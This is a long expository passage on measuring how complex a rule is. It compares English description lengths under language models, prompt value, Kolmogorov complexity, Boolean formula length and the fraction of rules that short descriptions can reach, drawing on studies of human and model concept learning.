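Here *H* is a description in English, *D* is a list of labels, and *L*(*D* | *H*) is minus the logarithm of the probability that a reader with the description assigns to those labels. The reader and the writer both have the inputs, so only the labels need encoding. A description shortens the total code when it takes fewer bits than it saves on the labels.

If true and false are equally common, encoding the labels of the six strings without a description takes six bits, one per label. Picking two words such as "design" and "save" from a vocabulary of a thousand already takes about 19 bits, so a description that includes them is longer than the six labels it would replace. With 32 strings, the description saves bits if its remaining words take fewer than 13 bits.

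The two-part code also suggests where a description should stop. An earlier example labeled the numbers from 1 to 100 by the rule "even", then reversed ten arbitrary labels. Without a description, the 100 labels take 100 bits. A reader who has the word "even" and gives 90% probability to the label it implies needs 0.15 bits for each of the 90 labels that agree and 3.3 bits for each of the ten that don't, or 47 bits in total. Including the word therefore shortens the total code if the word itself takes fewer than 53 bits.

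Naming one exception would save 3.2 bits, but picking one number out of a hundred takes 6.6. Naming all ten would save the whole 47 bits. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten numbers out of a hundred, so if each is equally likely, saying which ten takes 44 bits, and phrases like "but reverse" use up the remaining 3. The best description is therefore just "even", and the experimenter doesn't have to choose a tolerance.

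However, the answer depends on how many labels there are. If each number came up three times, naming an exception would save 9.5 bits, which could be more than it takes to name it. The labels for the eight objects take only eight bits to list in full, so an English description that takes as many bits as those in the table above can't shorten the total. With ten features instead of three, there are 1,024 labels, which take 1,024 bits to list. The 15-word description that begins "an odd number of" would replace them all with about 255 bits, even at 17 bits per word. The length of the description can measure the rule alone once the experimenter fixes the accuracy it has to reach, but the total can't, because it changes with the size of the dataset.

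The saving on its own is also a useful quantity. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, measures how much a prompt *p* helps a model produce a given text *z*. For a model that answers without thinking first, the value is

log₂ *P*(*z* | *p*) − log₂ *P*(*z*),

the number of bits that the prompt saves in encoding *z*. A prompt worth *b* bits makes the text 2ᵇ times as likely. If *z* is a list of 32 labels, a model that guesses gives it a probability of 1/2³². With a description that lets the model put 99% on each correct label, the list costs about half a bit, so the description is worth 31.5 bits. Pass argues that the length of a prompt doesn't capture its value, since a short hint can be decisive and a long prompt can be irrelevant or even harmful.

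Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer, so a model may still reach the answer without the prompt by thinking for longer. Pass accounts for this extra thinking. For each sampled chain of thought, it considers every point at which the model could have stopped and answered. It adds the bits needed for the answer at that point to the base-2 logarithm of the number of thinking tokens so far, and keeps the lowest total. If a model needs 4,096 tokens of thinking without the prompt and 64 with it, and is equally sure of the answer in both cases, the prompt is worth 6 bits. Pass takes the median over many chains, so one lucky chain hardly affects the result. A model typically needs 2ᵇ times as many tokens to reproduce the text without a prompt worth *b* bits as it does with the prompt.

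If a model has already worked out a rule from the examples, even a perfect description of the rule has almost no prompt value, whatever its code length. Prompt value is also a poor measure of how general a description is. Pass notes that a prompt which supplies a random string gets nearly full credit for helping the model produce it. Similarly, a "description" that lists the 32 labels would save all 32 bits but wouldn't help with any further input. The experimenter therefore has to measure the saving on inputs that the writer hasn't seen.

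### English hypotheses and human learning

A code length is minus the logarithm of a probability, so a language model that prices descriptions also says how plausible each one is before any data arrive. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, uses this as the starting point for a model of how people learn concepts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *C* after examples *x*₁ … *x*ₖ is proportional to

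*p*(*C*) × *p*(*x*₁ | *C*) × … × *p*(*x*ₖ | *C*).

Taking the negative logarithm turns the prior probability of a hypothesis into its code length, and the likelihoods of the examples into the number of bits needed to encode them. The most probable hypothesis therefore has the shortest two-part code.

Ellis first applied this to the "number game", in which people see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers are to belong. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Powers of two" covers seven numbers up to 100, so each example takes log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, to encode. "Even numbers" covers 50, so each example takes 5.6 bits. Four examples therefore take about 11 fewer bits under "powers of two", which makes it the better hypothesis unless its wording takes at least 11 bits more to encode. After one example the difference is under 3 bits, so the two hypotheses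 remain close. People who had seen only 16 were also unsure, rating 64 as about 50% likely to belong.

In Ellis's system, a language model reads the examples and proposes up to 100 hypotheses in English. The system translates each hypothesis into a short Python program that lists the numbers the hypothesis covers. It then weights each hypothesis by its prior and its fit to the examples. The predicted probability that a new number belongs to the concept is proportional to the total weight of the hypotheses that include that number.

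Ellis compared the predictions with the average ratings of eight people. A prior taken directly from the probabilities of CodeGen 350M, a small language model, fitted the ratings fairly well. Writing the hypotheses in Python instead of English made the fit considerably worse, even with a prior tuned to human judgements. This is some evidence that English is better than Python for measuring a concept's simplicity, although the sample was small.

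The next experiment used existing data from 1,596 people, who had learned 112 logical concepts about shapes of different sizes and colours. The system explained 81% of the variance in their responses, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. For these results, Ellis tuned the prior by converting each hypothesis into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and fitting a weight for each number to people's judgements. The original language-model prior was too sensitive to sentence structure to work well on these concepts. The results therefore support the idea that people learn as if weighing up English hypotheses, but not that code length is the right way to weigh them.

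Ellis also tested 16 new participants on two new concepts, shapes with the majority colour and shapes with the least common colour. The system predicted that people would learn the first after two batches of examples and the second after four. They learned the first after two and the second after three. Both concepts take only a few words of English, but a competing system could not express either with its 28 logical building blocks, which were chosen for the original 112 concepts.

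Like Hernández-Orallo's test, these experiments measured how people applied a concept, without asking them to state it. Ellis's system does state its hypotheses, and when it succeeded, its top hypothesis was usually a correct description. When people failed, its hypotheses sometimes suggested why. For one concept, an object belonged if it was the largest object overall and was also blue, but people seemed to have learned "the largest of the blue objects" instead.

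### Dependence on the model, the wording and the culture

Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and a short one under another, so the choice of code may determine the result. Using a language model removes some of this freedom, because the experimenter no longer designs a code by hand, but there are still many models to choose from.

The total leaves out the bits needed to describe the model, which contains a great deal of knowledge. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a self-contained description of a text could first describe the model and then encode the text with it. Stored at four bits per parameter, Qwen3-14B takes about 56 billion bits. That amount is the same for every rule, so it cancels out when two rules are compared under one model, but code lengths from different models are not directly comparable. Program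 length has a similar problem, but the invariance theorem limits the difference between programming languages to a fixed constant.

For the backwards months, the full rule takes 128.3 bits under Qwen3-14B, 114.8 under Qwen3-8B and 110.7 under Phi-4-reasoning, which is fairly close agreement. The conditional totals, which include computing steps, are much further apart, at 50.3, 113.5 and 127.7 bits, because Qwen3-14B could continue the sequence from a three-word hint while the other two needed the whole rule. When the same model scores a description and executes it, the model's skill at following hints affects the measured complexity more than the number of bits it assigns to a given text.

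On the 28 sequences shared by Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning, each model's complexities also predicted its own successes better than the other model's complexities did, by 0.18 and 0.07 in correlation. The two sets predicted the successes of the twelve other models about equally well. A measure meant to capture a property of the rule should therefore use complexities from a model that isn't under test.

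Small changes in wording also affect description length. After the first five backwards months, "Months spelled backwards" takes 37.2 bits, while "Months reversed" takes 38.0 despite being a word shorter. In the sequence of stars, tastes and days, "5 basic tastes" takes 31.6 bits and "The 5 basic tastes" takes 39.5. Searching for the wording with the fewest bits reduces this problem, but Hernández-Orallo's system measured "Months spelled backwards" without trying it out, so the reported 39.5 bits for that sequence is probably slightly too high.

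Using only the wording with the fewest bits also ignores how many other correct wordings there are. If a rule has ten equally good descriptions at 30 bits each, a model is ten times as likely to write one of them as to write any particular one, so the rule's effective length is about 26.7 bits. The combined probability of all correct statements is probably better for predicting whether a model will state a rule in any form, but estimating it requires many more descriptions.

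The same sequence of tastes shows how culture affects description length. Its thirteen visible terms include only sweet, sour, salty and bitter. With the hint "basic tastes", Qwen3-14B went back to sweet after bitter. With "5 basic tastes", which is less than one bit longer, it correctly continued with umami. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote rival descriptions based on the older Western list of four tastes and the list of six from Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. A reader who grew up with either list would need an explanation of the short hint.

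Hu makes the same point about the word "horse". An English speaker can convey the concept to a Chinese speaker with a one-line dictionary entry, but for people who have never seen a horse, the description has to cover its anatomy, behaviour and how it differs from other animals. Hernández-Orallo accepts that the test favours English and Western culture, and suggests adapting it to other languages and cultures by replacing the models that write the descriptions and measure their length in bits. Replacing them could change the code length considerably for a rule about tastes or horses, but a rule about odd and even numbers would probably still have a short description in most languages.

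## The length of a rule as a program or logical formula

People and language models may interpret "basic tastes" differently, but a program does the same thing on every computer that runs its language. Measuring a rule by the length of its shortest program therefore removes the influence of the reader's vocabulary and culture. The length still depends on the programming language, and for rules a sentence long, that choice can affect it more than the rule itself does.

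### Kolmogorov complexity and its constant

For a rule *f* and a programming language *A*, the Kolmogorov complexity of *f* is

*K*_A(*f*) = min { |*p*| : *A*(*p*, *x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x* },

where *p* is a program, |*p*| is its length in bits, and *A*(*p*, *x*) is the program's output on the input *x*. This is the effective description length with a computer as the reader and no tolerance for errors. Grünwald defines the measure for sequences, as the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence and then stops. A rule on a finite set becomes a sequence once someone fixes an order for the inputs and writes out the labels.

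A one-line program can print a sequence of 10,000 digits that repeats 0001. If each digit comes from a coin flip instead, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence, so it is about 10,000 bits long.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two general-purpose languages *A* and *B*, there is a constant *c* such that

|*K*_A(*f*) − *K*_B(*f*)| ≤ *c* for every rule *f*.

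Suppose a programmer writes an interpreter for *B* in language *A*. Any program in *B* can then run in *A* with the interpreter placed in front of it. The shortest program for a rule in *A* is therefore longer than the shortest one in *B* by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works in the other direction. The constant depends on the two interpreters but not on the rule.

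A constant of 10,000 bits makes little difference for a sequence of ten million bits, but it is far more than the 128 bits that Qwen3-14B assigned to the full English rule for the backwards months. An interpreter of 10,000 bits would also be very small, at only 1,250 characters of code. If two rules take 60 and 90 bits in *A*, and *c* = 10,000, the theorem allows either rule to have the shorter program in *B*. A language designer could make the 90-bit rule the shorter one in *B* by giving it a one-character command. The problem is worse for the six category types, because listing all the labels takes only eight bits.

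Grünwald accepts that the theorem is not very informative for small amounts of data, where the result may depend on details of a language's syntax. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, add that someone also has to choose how to write the objects as zeros and ones. The labels for "red" are 11110000 if the eight objects are listed with the red ones first, and 10101010 if the colours alternate. They note that for quantifiers, words such as "most" and "some", the choice of encoding can change which meanings come out as simpler.

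Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can return the right value for every sequence. If such a program existed, a few extra lines would make it search through all sequences and print the first one it found with a complexity above a million bits. The extended program would be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a sequence that no program of that length can print. Running every short program doesn't work either, because some of them run forever and no general method can tell which. A program that prints the sequence gives an upper bound on its complexity, as with English descriptions, but it usually can't be shown to be the shortest.

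Grünwald therefore recommends less expressive languages, in which we can always compute the length of the shortest description, but some regular patterns no longer have short descriptions in these languages.

### Counting feature mentions

The most common restricted language for rules like the six category types has only "and", "or" and "not". Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), measured a rule's Boolean complexity as the number of feature mentions in its shortest formula. "Red and large, or red and small" has four mentions, but it is equivalent to "red", so its complexity is 1. A negated feature counts as one mention, so "blue", written as "not red", has the same complexity as "red". For every type, a formula that lists the four objects satisfying the rule has 12 mentions, but the types differ in how much that formula can be shortened.

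The table uses the six rules from the first table of category types. It gives Feldman's values, the true minimum, and the minimum when the language also includes "xor" ("exclusive or").

| Type | Shortest and/or/not formula | Feldman | True minimum | With xor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | (red and large) or (blue and small) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | (red and square) or (large and round) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
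| IV | (red and (large or square)) or (large and square) | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | (red and (large or square)) or (blue and small and round) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | (red and ((large and square) or (small and round))) or (blue and ((large and round) or (small and square))) | 10 | 10 | 3 |

In the experiments by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, people found Type I easiest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and Type VI hardest. Feldman's values of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 reproduce this order exactly. But Feldman found the formulas with approximate techniques such as factoring, which missed shorter ones for Types III and IV. For Type III, the formula "(red and (large or square)) or (blue and large and round)" has six mentions, while the one in the table has four.

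Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, reported that a better minimization procedure changes some of the formula lengths, and that the new lengths no longer predict the order of difficulty for people. The true minimum lengths are the same for Types II and III, although people find Type III harder, and they differ among Types III, IV and V, which people find about equally hard. Type I still has the shortest formula and Type VI the longest.

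Feldman also ran a new experiment that went beyond these six types. Participants learned to recognise species of "amoeba" with three or four two-valued features. The rules covered all 41 types with two to four objects in one group, either the examples or the non-examples. Participants saw all the objects sorted into these two groups for a limited time, and then labelled each one. They made more mistakes on more complex rules, and fewer when the examples were the smaller group. Complexity and which group was smaller together explained about half of the variance in performance.

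The effect of group size also explains the old finding that people learn "and" rules more easily than "or" rules. Formula length cannot explain this, because "red and large" and "red or large" each mention two features. Among four objects that vary in two features, an "and" rule picks out one object and an "or" rule picks out three. A rule and its negation always have the same Boolean complexity, so the measure does not reflect which group a learner has to recognise.

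Finding the shortest formula is easy for three features, because a computer can check all 256 rules, but Feldman notes that it is intractable in general. It can also be hard in other restricted languages. *The complexity of formula minimization* proves this for a class of three-level formulas with parity gates, which test for an odd number of true inputs and allow short formulas for many rules.

### Which operators belong in the language

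Adding "exclusive or" changes the order. Type VI drops from 10 mentions to 3, because "red xor large xor square" is true exactly when an odd number of the three properties hold. An operator "odd number of" gives the same count. Type VI, which people find hardest, is now shorter than Types III and IV. Adding the operator "at least two of" reduces Type IV to 3 mentions, and adding "if ... then ..., otherwise ..." reduces Type III to 3, as in "if square then red, otherwise large". In a language with all of these operators, Types III to VI, which depend on all three features, have the same length. English has phrases for all of these operators, which is why its word counts for these types are close.

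Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik give a larger example from work by Carcassi and Szymanik. Four two-valued features allow 65,536 rules. A language with nine operators can express each rule in at most eight symbols. Some rules need 16 symbols in a language with only "not both" (NAND), and some need 35 in a language with only "or" and "not". All three languages can express every rule, so the experimenter needs a reason other than expressive power to prefer one.

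*The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) used how people learn rules to infer which logical operators their mental language contains. If learners prefer rules that are short in that language, the rules they find easy are evidence about which operators it has. For example, "red xor square" should be about as easy as "red or square" for someone with a built-in "xor", but harder for someone who has to build "xor" from "and", "or" and "not".

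Participants had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. They saw a set of one to five shapes, said which were wudsy, and then saw the correct answers, which stayed on the screen. Each rule had 25 sets. 1,596 people worked on 108 rules, ranging from "blue" to "every other object with the same shape is blue". They answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% expected from guessing. "Circle or blue" was among the easiest third of the rules, while "circle xor blue" was in the middle third.

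The researchers compared the candidate languages in three steps:

1. They wrote each language as a grammar that generates rules, so that rules with fewer steps are more probable before a learner sees any examples.
2. A simulated learner with limited memory used each grammar to update the probabilities of possible rules after each set, and predicted the answer for every shape in the next one.
3. They fitted the memory limit and the probability of each operator to people's answers, and compared how well the languages predicted them.

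A language with only NAND should make "or" rules hard, because "*A* or *B*" becomes "(*A* NAND *A*) NAND (*B* NAND *B*)". Piantadosi and colleagues found that people's answers better fitted a richer language that has more operators than it strictly needs. That language also included statements about all or some of the objects in a set, but not about all or some properties of objects.

This result supports a language closer to English than Feldman's, but it is evidence about learning. Participants also wrote down what they thought "wudsy" meant, and the researchers found these descriptions too ambiguous to analyse. People learning "the unique tallest" and people learning "one of the tallest" both wrote "tallest". The formulas for those two rules are different, and the English word is short partly because it leaves that difference out.

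Inferring the operators from learning data can also be unreliable. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that when Carcassi and Szymanik simulated learners with a known language, that language could be identified from the learning data in well under 1% of the simulated experiments. Inference succeeded only with few operators, a strong preference for short rules and a favourable design. Piantadosi and colleagues used a much wider range of rules, including ones that no and/or/not formula can express, which should make inference easier, but their data still support a family of rich languages more firmly than any exact list of operators.

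### Operator counts and language models

An early test of formula length on language models used rules about numbers. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) made up the word "bnik" for each model to learn from examples. For instance, 10 of Alice's 15 apples might count as "bnik" of the apples, while 3 out of 10 would not. After ten positive and ten negative examples, the model had to answer yes or no for a new case.

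The researchers measured a rule's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest expression. "Less than 5" has one operator, and "between 5 and 10" has three, because it joins two comparisons with "and". They sampled 18 rules at each level from one to five operators. They removed rules that meant the same, or nearly the same, as a simpler rule. For example, "more than 5 and not equal to 7" differs from "more than 5" only for the number 7, so a high score wouldn't show which of the two a model had learned.

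Accuracy fell as the number of operators rose:

| Model | Correlation over five class averages | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.961 | 0.009 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −0.898 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2-7B | −0.884 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2-72B | −0.854 | 0.065 |

For Qwen2-72B, the largest model, average accuracy fell from 90% with one operator to 74% with five. For Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 83% to 66%.

These correlations are strong partly because each one compares only five averages, and averaging over 18 rules hides how much those rules differ. For example, if the averages fell evenly from 90% to 74% and the rules within each class had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the correlation would be −1 over the five averages but about −0.43 over the 90 separate rules. The number of operators would then explain less than a fifth of the variance among the rules. Correlations based on five points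 are also very uncertain. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.99 to +0.11 for Qwen2-72B.

Accuracy falls with complexity on average, by 16 or 17 points for the two models above. The results don't show how well the number of operators predicts performance on a particular rule, or whether the number of English words would predict it better.

The classes also differ in their arithmetic. A rule with one operator compares Alice's apples with a fixed number. Every rule with two operators compares them with a fraction of all the apples, as in "more than half", because the grammar allows multiplication only between a listed fraction and the total. A model that is bad at fractions would therefore do worse on the two-operator rules even if length had no effect.

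All of these scores measure labelling, since no model had to define "bnik". A model can label well with the wrong rule. If there are 100 apples and the true rule is "between 5 and 10", a model that has learned "less than 10" labels every true case correctly and 91 of the 97 false ones. With half the test cases true, it would score about 97%. The two rules differ on six numbers, which is enough for the researchers' filter to treat them as different rules. If the model then output "less than 10" as its rule, it would be accurately describing the rule it followed, even though that isn't the true rule.

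### Later evidence on short rules and wrong answers

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* that such substitutions are common in people and in newer models. They studied wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, including 6,261 different wrong grids that people had drawn. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program for the correct rule, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it produced the same wrong grid. They found such programs for about half of people's wrong answers and about half of those from the reasoning models they tested.

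For people's answers to the 400 training puzzles, the programs for wrong answers had on average 19.1% fewer lines than the correct programs. The editing procedure could shorten a program but never lengthen it, so the researchers also ran it on correct answers, where it shortened programs by 5.2%. That leaves about 14 percentage points that the procedure doesn't explain. The predicted reduction also grew with the length of the correct program, from 5.8% at seven lines to 15.7% at 28 lines.

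The shorter rules also usually failed to fit some of the examples the person had seen. Only 1.7% of the wrong answers in this analysis came from programs that fitted them all. Models also tended to simplify and to explain only some of the examples, and how much they did so depended on their reasoning effort.

Program length therefore seems to affect where learners go wrong, at least when measured in a programming language designed for these puzzles. But the programs are reconstructions, often with several candidates for one answer, and LeGris and colleagues did not compare them with what the solvers said. If a model's stated rule is shorter than the true one, an experimenter should first check whether the stated rule predicts the model's answers.

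Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik are more sceptical about formula length. They review work on why natural languages have words for some quantifiers and not others. Most of these words express "monotone" quantifiers, such as "at least 4", which remains true as the count rises. "At least 6 or at most 2" is not monotone, and neural networks learned it more slowly. In a regression, ease of learning predicted a quantifier's monotonicity much better than formula length did, and adding formula length hardly improved the prediction.

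One proposal is to measure ease of learning directly, because quantifiers rank in a similar order across networks of quite different designs. This measure may explain the vocabulary of natural languages well, but it would not help much with verbalizability, because it cannot separate how hard a rule is to put into words from how hard it is to learn.

### Program length when a model is available

The measures so far give the program nothing to start from. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a program length that takes into account what a pretrained language model already contains. A task *T* consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over inputs, and a way of scoring answers. Its complexity at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is

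*C*(*T*_δ | θ) = min { |*P*| : score(*P*_θ) ≥ δ },

where *P*_θ is a program that can use the weights. For a classification rule, the score is the share of correct labels, so δ corresponds to 1 − ε in the definition of effective description length. The model's own size doesn't count towards the total.

The researchers wanted to know how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. They looked for short programs that contain either a prompt, training examples used to train the model further, or changes to the model's weights. They used the model's probabilities to compress the prompts and examples, so the length of a prompt is its compressed length plus the length of the script that unpacks it.

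For each task they plotted the best performance at each program length. Prompts generally worked best among the shortest programs, training examples among medium ones, and weight changes among the longest. On school mathematics problems, a program of 4,358 bits raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, reached 78.4%, and much larger programs did not do substantially better. The researchers compare 151 kilobytes to the size of a single image, but it is very long for a description. At ten bits a word, it would correspond to 120,000 words of English.

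The curve also depends on the model's training. With only its initial training, SmolLM3, a smaller model, kept improving on the same problems until programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After its later training, which included data for this task, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference.

Program length given a model has a useful relationship to English. Suppose a description *d* lets the model label inputs with accuracy δ. A program that contains *d* as a prompt is then one of the permitted programs, so

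*C*(*f*_δ | θ) ≤ *c*(*d*) + *s*,

where *c*(*d*) is the code length of the description under the model and *s* is the length of the script. In these experiments the script for prompts took 3,704 bits, which is more than most one-sentence rules would take, but it is the same for every rule and an experimenter can subtract it.

If training examples or weight changes give a much shorter program for a rule than any English description does, the model can learn the rule from less information without using words. Such rules would be good candidates for rules that a model applies but can't state. This remains a prediction, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested broad tasks, not single rules, and did not ask the models to explain what they had learned. It would also be hard to test, because the lengths found in English and in code are only upper bounds on the shortest possible lengths.

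### Three rules with different lengths in English and code

The measures differ most clearly on rules that depend on knowledge, counting or exact numbers.

| Rule | English | And/or/not formula | Program without a model | Program with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text mentions an animal | 3 words | one mention for each animal name | a list of animal names | a short question to the model |
| Odd number of three properties | 8 words | 10 mentions | one short line | the same short line |
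| Weighted sum of 12 facts exceeds a threshold | under 30 words with short coefficients | very long | one line and the coefficients | the same line and coefficients |

"Mentions an animal" is short in English because the reader already knows which words name animals. A program without a pretrained model has to include that knowledge. A list of 2,000 names with eight characters each takes 128,000 bits before compression, and a program using it would still wrongly count "cricket bat" as a mention of an animal. If the inputs are strings over a thousand-word vocabulary that includes 40 animal names, picking out those 40 words takes only about 238 bits, but that number depends on the vocabulary as much as on the rule. A program that can call a pretrained model only needs to contain the question of whether the text mentions an animal.

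If each feature is a 1 or a 0, the Python expression `sum(x)%2` computes parity in eight characters, however many features there are. The length of an and/or/not formula for parity grows with the square of the number of features, and reaches 256 mentions of features for 16 features. English is closer to Python, because it has the phrase "an odd number". Access to a pretrained model doesn't shorten the program, which can count without it. The short program is therefore no evidence that the model can learn or apply the rule.

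A description of the weighted sum has to include the coefficients, whether it is in English or code. Twelve two-digit numbers take about 80 bits if all values are equally likely, and the instruction to multiply, add and compare is short in either language. An and/or/not formula is much longer. Even if the facts are all yes-or-no and the weights are equal, "at least six of the twelve" is satisfied by any of 924 combinations of six facts. Listing these combinations takes 5,544 mentions of individual facts, although nesting the clauses can shorten the formula.

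## The share of possible rules that short descriptions can reach

Changing the language changes which rules have short descriptions, but no language has short descriptions for most rules, because there aren't enough to go round. The reachable fraction measures this shortage. For a set of rules *S* and a budget of *b* bits, it is

*F*(*b*) = |{ *f* in *S* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *b* }| / |*S*|,

where *L*(*f*) is the effective description length, here counted in bits.

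There are 2ᵏ strings of exactly *k* bits, so there are 2ᵇ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most *b* bits, including the empty one. A reader who applies descriptions consistently gets at most one rule from each. With *n* two-valued features there are 2ⁿ inputs. Each can be true or false, which makes 2^(2ⁿ) rules. If *S* contains all of them, then

*F*(*b*) < 2^(*b* + 1 − 2ⁿ).

Ten binary features give 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for assigning them binary labels. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ descriptions of at most 500 bits, so they can reach at most 2⁻⁵²³ of the rules. More than half of the rules need at least 1,023 bits, one bit less than a list of all the labels.

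*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) uses a rate of 10 bits per English word, so 500 bits is about 50 words. The rate is based on Simplified Technical English, a restricted language for maintenance manuals with 875 approved general words, because log₂ 875 is just under 10. The paper's other rate, 1 bit per character, would give about 83 words if each word has five letters and a space. Measurements with language models support the second rate for long texts. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3.7 bits per token on 925 fiction stories, close to 1 bit per character.

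A description of a rule is much shorter than a story, though. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the code length per character keeps falling as the model's context grows, up to about 10,000 characters. An average over long texts therefore underestimates the bits per word in a single sentence, so 50 words is the more realistic conversion.

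With three features the bound doesn't exclude anything once the budget reaches eight bits, which allow 511 descriptions for only 256 rules. A list of up to four true objects takes at most 12 words, and for the remaining rules the writer can say "all but" and list the false ones, so English reaches all 256. Smaller budgets reach at least these shares:

| Budget | Rules reached | Share of 256 | Descriptions added |
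|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 3% | "red", "all", "none" |
| 2 words | 20 | 8% | "red squares" |
| 3 words | 46 | 18% | "large red squares", "red or square", "red xor square" |
| 12 words | 256 | 100% | lists of objects |

The six category types can therefore show how description lengths differ between rules, but they can't show that most rules have no short description, because that is true only with more features. With 20 features, listing a rule's labels takes over a million bits, or about 105,000 words at 10 bits each, and most rules can't be described in much less.

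### Allowing some wrong labels

Short descriptions can reach more rules if the reader is allowed a few mistakes, because each description then also covers rules close to the one it describes. With 1,024 equally likely inputs and an error tolerance of 10%, a description covers every rule that differs from the one it describes in at most 102 labels.

To find out what share of all rules that is, suppose someone makes up a rule by flipping a coin for each of the *N* inputs. The probability that the result differs from a given rule in at most a share ε of the labels, for ε below one half, is no more than

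2^(−*N*(1 − *H*(ε))), where *H*(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

This is a special case of an inequality that Arora and Zhang prove for coins with any bias. *H* is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. At ε = 0.1, *H* is 0.469, so one description covers at most 2⁻⁵⁴³ of the rules. Fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ descriptions together cover less than 2⁻⁴² of the rules, or about one in four trillion.

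A reported reachable fraction means little without its tolerance, because the bound rises quickly with the tolerance and reaches 1 at about 11%. Above that, the counting argument no longer rules out that 500 bits are enough for every rule, although it doesn't show that English has suitable descriptions. At a tolerance of 50%, the descriptions "true" and "false" cover every rule, because one of them is right for at least half of the inputs.

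### What the fraction measures

The reachable fraction describes a set of rules, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular rule has a short description. For example, the odd-number rule on ten features has a 15-word description, which makes it one of the very few rules that can be described in 50 words or fewer.

The bound applies to any reader and any language, as long as the experimenter fixes both before choosing the rule. A reader who knows more mathematics can apply "prime" or "odd number of", so short descriptions can reach different rules, but the number of short descriptions stays the same. A more capable model could therefore describe more of the rules that people care about, but it still could not briefly describe most rules on ten features.

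The true fraction is also well below the bound, because many strings of words describe no rule and many others are different wordings of the same rules. If every reachable rule had 1,000 equally short wordings, the number of rules reached would fall by a factor of 1,000, as if the budget were about 10 bits smaller.

It would be a mistake to conclude from 2⁻⁵²³ that models usually follow rules nobody can state. The count gives every table of labels the same weight, and almost all of these tables look like coin flips. A model would rarely learn such a table, except by memorizing it. A more relevant quantity weights each rule by how often a learner acquires it:

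*F*_Q(*b*) = the sum of *Q*(*f*) over all rules *f* with *L*(*f*) ≤ *b*,

where *Q*(*f*) is the probability that the learner ends up with rule *f*. It depends on the learner, the training data and the tasks, so it isn't a property of the rules alone.

### The rules that neural networks tend to learn

The two fractions could differ enormously. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small neural network with seven two-valued inputs that can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ rules on those inputs. They set its weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which rule it computed each time. Some rules came up again and again, whereas they would almost certainly have seen no repeats if all rules were equally likely. All the frequent rules were simple, as measured by how far a standard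 compression method can shorten the list of labels, and they also tended to have short logical formulas.

The probability of the rule at rank *r*, counting from the most frequent, was close to 1/(88.7 × *r*). If this pattern holds for all 2¹²⁸ rules, the 2⁶⁴ most probable ones account for about half of the total probability. If each of these had a 64-bit description, the weighted fraction at that budget would be at least about one half, while the unweighted fraction would be below 2⁻⁶³. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the ranks that ten billion samples can reach, and it assumes that the frequent rules have short descriptions in the chosen language.

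Those networks were untrained. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether the bias affects learning. They used networks whose bias toward simple rules weakens when the initial weights are more spread out. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it fitted every label, then tested it on the other 64. Networks with a stronger bias made far fewer mistakes on simple rules than those with a weaker bias, but both did badly on very complex rules. A learner that chose at random among all rules fitting the 64 training labels did no better than guessing.

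Even in the networks with the weaker preference, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule. These networks still usually produced complex rules, because there are so many more of them. The number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so each rule's probability has to halve with each bit just to make simple and complex rules equally common. The networks with the stronger preference came close to this balance.

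Researchers disagree about how much of this preference comes from the network's design and how much from training. Mingard and colleagues hold that training finds each rule about as often as sampling random weights and keeping only those that fit the training labels. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) made the same comparison with better-chosen initial weights and found that training consistently led to rules that generalized better than those from random weights. Trained networks are therefore safer for estimating *Q*.

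The preference for simplicity also depends on the network's design. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that changing common components, such as layer normalization, which rescales the activity in each layer, can weaken or remove this preference. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, also produced sequences of low complexity when their weights were random.

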